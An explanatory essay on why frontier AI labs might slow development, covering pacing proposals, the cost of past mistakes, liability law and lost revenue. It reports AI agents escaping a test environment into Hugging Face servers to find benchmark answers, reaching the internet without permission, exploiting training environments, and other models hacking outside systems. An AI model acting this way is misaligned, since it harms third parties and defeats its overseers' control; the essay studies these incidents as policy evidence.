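# Why a frontier AI lab might choose to slow down: costly mistakes, influence over the rules, and pressure from rivals

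## What does it mean for an AI lab to slow down, and what is the argument that it should want to?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). During 2026 the leaders of several of these companies began to argue that the industry should move more slowly. The familiar argument is that powerful AI could seriously harm the public, and the research that would make it safe takes time. Slowing down may also benefit the lab itself. The lab gives up some revenue and part of its lead, but it may make fewer expensive mistakes and have more say in the rules that later bind everyone. The standard objection is that rivals will take the revenue and the lead that the slower lab gives up.

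Labs earn most of their money by running models they have already trained, which engineers call inference. Consumers pay subscriptions, and businesses pay by the amount of text a model processes. Training a new model earns nothing until the model goes on sale, and it takes computing power (called compute) from the same specialised chips that serve paying customers. Investors cover much of the cost of training because they expect far larger revenue later. For example, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, citing two profitable quarters in a row and a potential market of $30 trillion. Much of such a company's value depends on models that do not exist yet, so a delay of a few months can matter a great deal to it.

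### Four ways to slow down

People use "slowing down" for quite different decisions. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an early defence of the idea, included a general drop in the speed of progress, a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, and a halt to some kinds of work until researchers could show them to be safe. A single company has a narrower set of options, each with different drawbacks.

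The most visible way to slow down is to delay a release or limit it to certain customers. OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models altogether (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The lab loses sales immediately, but its research need not slow, because staff can keep using the unreleased model to write code and run experiments. Capabilities inside the company may therefore grow as fast as before, even if it looks cautious to customers.

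When a lab delays a training run, by contrast, its existing products keep earning, and the cost comes months later, when its next model arrives after a competitor's. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed its own delay in November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

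A newer way to slow down is to keep a finished model out of the lab's own research for a while. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. If the newest model speeds up research the most, making researchers wait to use it slows this loop, even while customers are already paying for the model. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this so short that it left him almost speechless (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had suggested something closer to nine months, about twenty times as long.

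Finally, a lab can move compute from capability work to safety research or to customers. The AI Futures Project sketched a rule under which a company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving at most 5% for building more capable models. IFP, a Washington think tank, found the word "pacing" vague and proposed defining it in roughly this way, as a shift of resources from the most dangerous automated research to deployment or safety. This kind of slowdown is probably the most likely to pay for itself, since compute that serves customers earns money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a shift towards safety work would be "selfishly good for the individual labs" and would raise their sales (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). That may be right, but companies that compete for every customer should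 then have made the shift already. Either they misjudge their own interest, as Mowshowitz believes, or they value a lead in capability more than the extra sales.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It differs from a pause, which is a temporary halt to training or other capability work. Progress under pacing can still be very fast. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Ball expects automated research to speed progress up enormously, and wants to moderate that acceleration.

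### Alone, on condition, or under a common rule

A lab practises unilateral restraint when it slows down regardless of what its rivals do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes two forms of it in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead", which means using its spare months to work on safety without falling behind. A company without a lead can only drop out of the race. A company gives up much less by burning a lead than by dropping out, but it can do so only while the lead lasts.

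A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down if rivals verifiably do the same. It requires nothing of the lab until they agree, so it is easy to make. Many of the labs' older safety pledges look similar but don't depend on what rivals do. Meta promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company could not mitigate. Because that promise is triggered by danger and would bind Meta even if every competitor carried on, it is a form of unilateral restraint.

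A common rule limits every competing lab at once, by law or by enforceable agreement. Under a good rule, no lab loses ground to a domestic rival, though companies in countries outside the rule may still gain. A chief executive who endorses "slowing down" may mean only that they support a common rule, and their lab can keep racing until that rule exists.

### What "rational" means here

A choice is rational here if it serves the lab's own aims, given what its leaders can know at the time. Profit is one aim, and some labs also have a mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part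 2*).

A lab's mission can favour speed as much as caution. Fortune (2026), reporting on the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, described the theory that no rival will act as responsibly, so the responsible company should develop advanced AI first. Amodei concedes that although a leading company can do more to push others towards better practice, it also speeds up the field by staying ahead.

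A lab's mission can also make the argument too easy, because any sacrifice becomes rational if the lab puts enough weight on the public good. A harder test is how much of the argument holds when one counts only money, legal exposure, staff and the firm's survival. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks none of it does. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he maintains that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Not delaying the sale is fair evidence that the company wants the money, but weaker evidence that slower development would cost it money, which is the point in dispute.

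The best pace for a lab can be faster or slower than the best pace for society. When a lab moves fast, part of the danger it creates falls on other people, and the lab has no commercial reason to count that part (economists would call it an externality, in this case a hazard externality). So a company may sensibly run a risk that the public would refuse. It may also gain from restraint that harms the public, for instance if its caution leads to rules that keep out smaller competitors.

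### The four premises

The claim that a lab would do well to slow down, for its own sake, rests on four premises:

1. Waiting reduces errors.
2. The lab itself bears enough of the loss from an error to care.
3. Restraint gives the lab valuable influence over the rules.
4. Rivals do not take away the gain in the meantime.

A rough inequality shows how they fit together. Slowing down pays if

Δp · s · L + I > R + C

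where Δp is the fall in the probability of a serious error, L the total loss such an error would cause, s the share of that loss that lands on the lab, I the value of the influence gained, R the revenue the lab forgoes by waiting, and C whatever rivals capture for good. The first three premises make the left side large. The fourth keeps C small.

Waiting reduces errors only if staff do something useful with the time. If a lab merely holds a model back for a month, Δp is close to zero.

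The lab's share of the loss tends to shrink as the disaster grows. Amodei has warned that within six to twelve months a more capable group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so beyond some point any further harm falls on others. Self-interest therefore gives a lab stronger reasons to avoid moderate accidents, which end in lawsuits and lost customers, than to avoid the worst ones. Its owners would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, but only they would have received the lab's profits.

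On influence, Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms". Such a crackdown was a real possibility, since Senator Bernie Sanders was by then pressing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced systems. But the goodwill a lab earns by slowing down may spread across the whole industry. A lab that keeps racing could then benefit from milder rules that a slower competitor helped secure, in which case the slower lab's I is smaller than it looks.

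The argument depends most on its premise about rivals, which advocates of pacing state carefully. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a claim that covers labs that slow down together but leaves open what happens to one that slows down alone. Advocates can also defend the premise by doubting that the lead is worth so much. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If customers mostly want reliable products at a stable price, a rival gains less by getting ahead on capability.

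A critic can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) frames this objection as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off if they cooperated, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does. All the labs may prefer a slower race, but none can risk slowing down alone. The same reasoning applies to countries. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the economist Christian Catalini doubted China would hold back just because American labs did. On this view, restraint either fails because the cautious lab loses its place, or never begins because its leaders expect that loss.

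Some people who worry about the race reject that description of it. Carlsmith argues that if a catastrophe is bad enough for the winner as well, a lab or a country may prefer to hold back as long as the others do, which makes the situation easier than a prisoner's dilemma. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further and thinks stopping alone is already rational, partly because one lab's halt makes it easier for others to follow. Irving adds that this isn't true by definition, since it depends on how dangerous the situation is. That seems right, so the dispute over premise four is partly about the size of L.

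### How the idea reached company leaders

In December 2022 Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. Three months later the idea was front-page news. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signers called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with a government moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, but training continued. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to back it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, although the heads of all the major companies signed a later statement on AI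 risk that did not call for restrictions.

The next calls to slow down came from inside the labs. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, and disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that it had 1,134 signatures on the first day and more than 1,200 by the second. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers included senior people but were a minority of staff. By one count that evening, they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

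The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they explained that each company was under intense pressure not to do so alone. In the terms used above, they wanted the means to make a common rule. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the next day that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

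Pressure on the labs grew in early September, when the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged them to pace development together, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and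 limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who can check whether a lab keeps a promise to slow down but do not themselves slow development.

Amodei also explained why the same idea had made "little sense" in 2023, when it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and Amodei thinks that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In 2022, Grace had recorded much the same position among the objections to slowing down, namely that labs should get close to dangerous AI and then stop to do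 the safety work.

This explanation is persuasive about alignment experiments but less so about the 2023 letter, whose signers had proposed a use for the time. They wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors. In July 2026 Amodei signed a statement lamenting that the world still lacked the tools to pace development. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's commercial position had changed. It released its first Claude model in the same month as the 2023 letter, and by September 2026 Karpf judged that it was winning the race. A company that is ahead can use up some of its lead by slowing down, which a company just starting out cannot do. Both explanations fit Amodei's change of mind, and nothing he has published helps decide between them.

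Three AI lab leaders endorsed the essay within hours. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. Eastern time, an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". According to an interview released that day, OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but added that the details needed working through. None of the three specified a pace in his reply. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing without waiting for the government. He wrote that a refusal would show the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it should restrain.

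Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, added an outline for legislation and the 14-day waiting period. It also distinguished more clearly than the first between pausing and slowing down, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but a slowdown necessary now. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day that this gets the order wrong (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to negotiate an international deal.

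## What do mistakes cost the lab that makes them?

The second premise is that a lab bears enough of the damage from its own mistakes to want to avoid them. Customers may leave, a court may award damages, or a regulator may withdraw permission to operate. Staff may have to investigate the mistake instead of building the next model. Partners and investors may lose trust in the company, and legislators may pass stricter laws, although those would affect the whole industry.

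Companies rarely publish what their mistakes cost them, so there is little evidence. The few cases with usable figures suggest that the cost depends only loosely on how much harm the mistake did. Some serious mistakes cost a company almost nothing, while a road accident with one victim helped end a business on which its owner had spent more than $10 billion.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a hacking benchmark that staff were testing them on. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The company published a fuller technical report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers,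 downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI.

The investigation is the only cost that has a dollar estimate. OpenAI staff told a security conference that they had used 3 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to search more than 7 billion log entries. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), three infrastructure experts estimated that this work cost between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip. OpenAI may have taken the compute from its existing research budget instead of buying more, in which case it gave up some research.

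The delay to its research probably cost more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. The company stopped part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the model activity it covers. The breach accounts for only some of this delay and expense. OpenAI had separately found signs that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

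Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company responded to the hack by replacing credentials, bringing in outside forensic specialists and keeping teams at work around the clock. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build better defences. Delangue had not sued and nothing obliged OpenAI to pay, although The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* likened the request to an invoice. OpenAI had not agreed when the article appeared. The $100 million request is therefore weak evidence of what the incident cost OpenAI.

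State officials reacted quickly. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states had jointly demanded an explanation from the company. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, and California's attorney general later did the same, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Delaware's Department of Justice then opened an investigation, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. This investigation may worry OpenAI most, because the same department had approved the company's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier. A subpoena takes up lawyers' time and can lead to penalties, but it is not itself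 a penalty.

Investors kept funding OpenAI after the breach. In mid-September they offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company wanted $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). Nothing in the reported terms ties the $300 billion gap to the breach, and buyers usually offer less than sellers ask. By November OpenAI had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

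Customers kept paying too. OpenAI ended September with annualised revenue of $50 billion, 77% more than a year earlier. Its sales to businesses, where a security failure ought to hurt most, had more than doubled. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that growth had been slow in the first half of the year, before the breach, and had picked up after the June launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that did the hacking.

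The largest cost may still be to come. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect its share price when it goes public, which the company has postponed until 2027. If investors then value the company just 1% lower, the loss would be around $12 billion, far more than the investigation cost.

OpenAI had enough time to prevent the breach but did not use it well. In late May an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that led staff to the same message board, and those on call decided to let the test continue. OpenAI concedes in its report that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. An extra month would have made little difference if staff had treated the alerts in the same way.

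Delay might have helped with another part of the failure. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which may have taught them to do so. Slower training, with more checks between runs, would have given researchers a better chance of noticing this. So the incident partly supports the first premise, that waiting reduces errors, though most of the missed opportunities needed attention more than time.

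### Paying up and growing anyway

Anthropic's largest known payment for a mistake came from a copyright case. Authors sued the company for copying their books, and in June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each. If the case had gone to trial, Anthropic could have owed up to $150,000 per book for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion in total.

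The settlement was the largest publicly reported copyright recovery in American history, but investors seem to have taken it calmly. Three days before the parties announced the sum, Anthropic had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, so the payment was less than 1% of the company's value. A year later, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion in its share sale, although Deutscher notes that several of its investors thought this unrealistic.

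More patience would have prevented this error. Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, most of them in 2021, partly to avoid the slow process of licensing or buying books. It later bought print books in bulk and scanned them, which the judge ruled lawful. But the shortcut may still have been worthwhile for the company. At an assumed $20 a copy, seven million books would have cost $140 million, more than the $124 million that Anthropic raised in its first funding round in 2021. The company could not have afforded them all then, but by 2025 it could afford a bill ten times larger. A lab that expects to grow this fast has a reason to take legal risks early and pay for them later.

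xAI's record with its chatbot Grok gives even less support to the second premise. In July 2025, after xAI changed Grok's instructions, the chatbot praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. The company apologised and said that the faulty update had been live for 16 hours. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Wired reported that US officials had dropped Grok from a planned purchasing deal for federal agencies. Yet within a week the Defense Department had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. By late September the purchasing deal was back on, at 42 cents per agency.

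Around the start of 2026, users of X found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. On 6 January, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. SpaceX bought xAI a month later in a deal that valued it at $250 billion.

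A day of testing would probably have caught the faulty instructions of July 2025. It's less clear that more time would have helped with the images, because the tool did roughly what xAI had allowed, and the company's first response was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. Slowing down helps prevent accidents, but it does little about harm that comes from a company's design choices.

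Customers and investors may have stayed because most of the people harmed were not customers. Hugging Face, the authors and the people in the photographs had little business to withdraw. Investors expected future revenue to be far larger than any fine. Customers also had fewer alternatives because other labs had similar faults. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside systems, yet its third-quarter revenue was still more than twelve times that of a year earlier.

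### Small harms with large bills

An error by Google's new chatbot, Bard, hurt nobody but cost its owner far more money, at least on paper. In February 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Google published an advertisement in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8% that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. The shares had regained their earlier price by the middle of May.

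Someone with a search engine could have prevented the mistake in five minutes, but the mistake alone probably doesn't explain the $100 billion loss in Google's market value. Microsoft had demonstrated its own AI search the day before, and when the engineer Dmitri Brereton showed a week later that this demonstration also contained invented figures, Microsoft's shares barely moved. Investors more likely took Bard's error as a sign that Google was losing to Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, a chief executive has at least as much reason to fear falling behind as being wrong, which would discourage a lab from slowing down.

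The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is the nearest thing to a full-scale test of whether mistakes seriously harm the lab that makes them, though Cruise was not an AI lab. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. By the end of the year its chief executive had resigned and it had cut about a quarter of its staff.

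Cruise paid only about $2.1 million in fines, made up of $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. Press reports put its settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident doesn't explain the whole loss. But Cruise never resumed driverless rides for paying passengers.

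Being open with regulators would probably have done more to save Cruise's permits than being more cautious. More testing might have exposed the fault in the software, which had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact and which engineers corrected within weeks. Cruise also had a warning in August, when the state asked it to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. But the company's conduct after the accident did the most damage. The Department of Motor Vehicles complained that Cruise had not at first shown its officials the footage of the dragging. A review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

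Unlike the AI labs, Cruise needed a permit to operate, and a state agency could take that permit away in a day. American regulators issued no comparable permit for training or selling an AI model when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, House members presented a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft with a similar power. If either became law, a lab would face the kind of loss that Cruise did, and the second premise would become much stronger.

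### Why the lab's loss stops short of the harm

In the cases so far, a company could have paid for all the direct damage if a court had ordered it to, but in a catastrophe it could not. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed firms that are "judgment-proof", meaning that they do not own enough to pay what a court might award against them. Such a firm treats any harm larger than its assets as if the harm were equal to its assets. It therefore spends too little on safety and takes part in dangerous activities that it would avoid if it had to pay in full.

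Suppose a lab worth $500 billion has a 2% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm over the coming year, and a delay of a few months would cut that chance to 1%. The delay would reduce the expected harm by $20 billion (1% of $2 trillion). But the lab can lose at most $500 billion, so the delay is worth only $5 billion to its owners (1% of $500 billion). If the delay costs $8 billion, the lab will go ahead without it, even though waiting would have left society $12 billion better off on average.

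Even this example overstates the lab's incentive to delay, since it assumes that the victims always win in court. If they had only an even chance of winning, the delay would be worth $2.5 billion to the lab. Its owners also have no financial reason to make a disaster smaller unless they can bring the harm below $500 billion. For example, they would save nothing from safety work that reduced the damage from $2 trillion to $600 billion, even though it would spare other people $1.4 trillion in harm.

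A richer lab has more to lose. At its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could in principle pay for more than 60% of the damage from the same disaster, so its owners would have a stronger reason to prevent it than the owners of a smaller company with an equally dangerous model. This suggests that the leading labs should find it easier to be cautious than those trying to catch up, which also have more to gain from taking risks.

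Near misses don't correct the problem, because a lab pays only for the harm that happened, not the harm it risked. Even Amodei, who took the Hugging Face breach as a serious warning, called its economic damage "minimal". A company that looked only at its accounts would conclude that it could afford such accidents.

Rival labs also bear some of the damage. The "kill switch" bill would apply to them as well, although OpenAI's models caused the breach. If a disaster at one lab led to laws that cut the value of two competitors, each worth $500 billion, by a fifth, they would lose $200 billion between them, and the lab at fault would owe them nothing. Harsher law is therefore a poor deterrent for any single company, because it raises costs for every lab and doesn't put the careless one at a disadvantage.

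Rivals can also benefit from a disaster. After Cruise's cars left the streets, its competitor Waymo kept its permits, and a year later it was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. How a disaster affects a company and its rivals depends largely on whether regulators and customers blame that company or the technology. The Next Web reported disagreement over this in the Hugging Face case. Delangue called the breach the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, which would make it a problem for the whole field, while some security researchers blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its test environment properly. If regulators and customers also blame OpenAI, it will bear more of the consequences itself and have more reason to be careful next time.

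### What liability would change

Tort law, under which victims sue for compensation, is the usual way of making a company pay for harm to others. It raises s, the share of the loss that the lab bears. Until recently nobody had tested how it applies to an AI agent that acts against its developer's wishes. The legal group LASST tried to in September 2026, when it sued OpenAI in California over the breach. Its complaint accuses the company of unfairly "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST says that the response to the incident diverted its own work and resources. It wants an injunction, a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to other people's computers. It is not asking for a large payment, but an order restricting how OpenAI trains its models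 could cost the company more than any likely damages.

A 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, so OpenAI cannot defend itself by blaming the model. The plaintiffs may still struggle to prove what employees knew, since their complaint alleges either actual knowledge or "willful blindness".

Members of Congress have proposed going further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Senators who supported such liability argued, as the economists do, that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). In the House,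 Representative Lori Trahan drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Senate draft that Stan described would give AI companies a duty of care but also override state AI laws, so its net effect on a lab's exposure is uncertain.

The form of liability matters as well as the amount. Under strict liability a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell showed that when a firm cannot pay in full, negligence can produce more care than strict liability, which is easiest to see by returning to the lab worth $500 billion:

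| Rule | Expected payout if the lab waits | Expected payout if it does not | Most it would spend on waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Negligence, where reasonable care means waiting | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Waiting halves the lab's expected payout under strict liability but removes it completely under negligence, so under negligence the lab would accept the delay that costs $8 billion. The lab would not spend the full $20 billion that waiting is worth to society under either rule.

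The result for negligence holds only if a court decides that a reasonable lab would have waited. Judges and juries are used to asking whether a company skipped a known precaution, such as isolating a test environment. They would find it much harder to decide whether a company should have trained a model in March or in September. Strict liability may therefore be more practical for the decision to slow down, since the lab makes that judgement itself and pays for any harm that results.

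In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should get round the limit on what a firm can pay by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a court found that the Hugging Face breach had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm would be $2 billion, which OpenAI could pay while it was still solvent. The lab would then pay for the risk before the catastrophe, when the payment could still influence its behaviour.

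American law makes such awards difficult. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If Hugging Face could prove losses of $20 million, the usual ceiling would be $180 million, less than a tenth of the $2 billion. Legislators could set a different rule, or require labs to carry insurance, so that they paid a premium for the risk every year whether or not anything went wrong. No insurer could cover a loss of $2 trillion, but insurance could still cover smaller accidents that a lab couldn't pay for itself.

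Criminal liability is not limited by what the company owns, because a person serves the prison sentence. The prospect of prison might influence executives more than any fine their shareholders would pay, but it could also make them secretive. OpenAI won praise for describing its failure in detail, and the states then sent subpoenas. The next lab to discover a breach may publish less, unless the law punishes concealment more heavily than the error, as California's regulators in effect did to Cruise.

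Stronger liability might not slow a lab down, because it would encourage the lab to find the cheapest way to reduce its expected payout. That will often be monitoring, better-isolated tests or a faster response to alerts. Delay becomes the best option only when no such measures are left, for instance because researchers don't yet know how to make a more capable model safe, however much the lab spends.

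## What does waiting cost, and when does it pay for a single lab?

A lab that waits accepts a fairly certain cost to reduce the chance of a loss. Outsiders once could only guess at that cost, but Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares in November 2026, and they make a rough estimate possible. The estimates here assume that rivals keep to their plans and do not react to the delay.

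### The price of a few weeks

Anthropic's sales grew so fast in 2026 that waiting a few weeks could matter a great deal. Revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter, and the company expected $10.9 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.95 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). In July, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion a year. By 31 October, Anthropic's sales alone were running at $81 billion a year, or $1.6 billion a week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

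A lab that delays a new model keeps earning revenue from its existing ones but loses some growth. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $6 billion in 13 weeks. If that growth had come six weeks later, quarterly revenue would have been about $2.8 billion lower until the company caught up. New models account for only part of the growth, since some of it comes from businesses discovering the old ones. If new models brought in half of it, and the lab caught up after one quarter, a six-week delay would cost about $1.4 billion in revenue. This is a rough guess, but it gives the order of magnitude.

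The third quarter also offers a rough test of what happens when a lab's models fall behind. Anthropic's growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown to a weak period for the company's models relative to OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that summer is a slow season. Revenue still grew by roughly half that quarter. Every ten percentage points of quarterly growth were worth about $1.1 billion, so a weak quarter can easily cost more than the delay imagined above.

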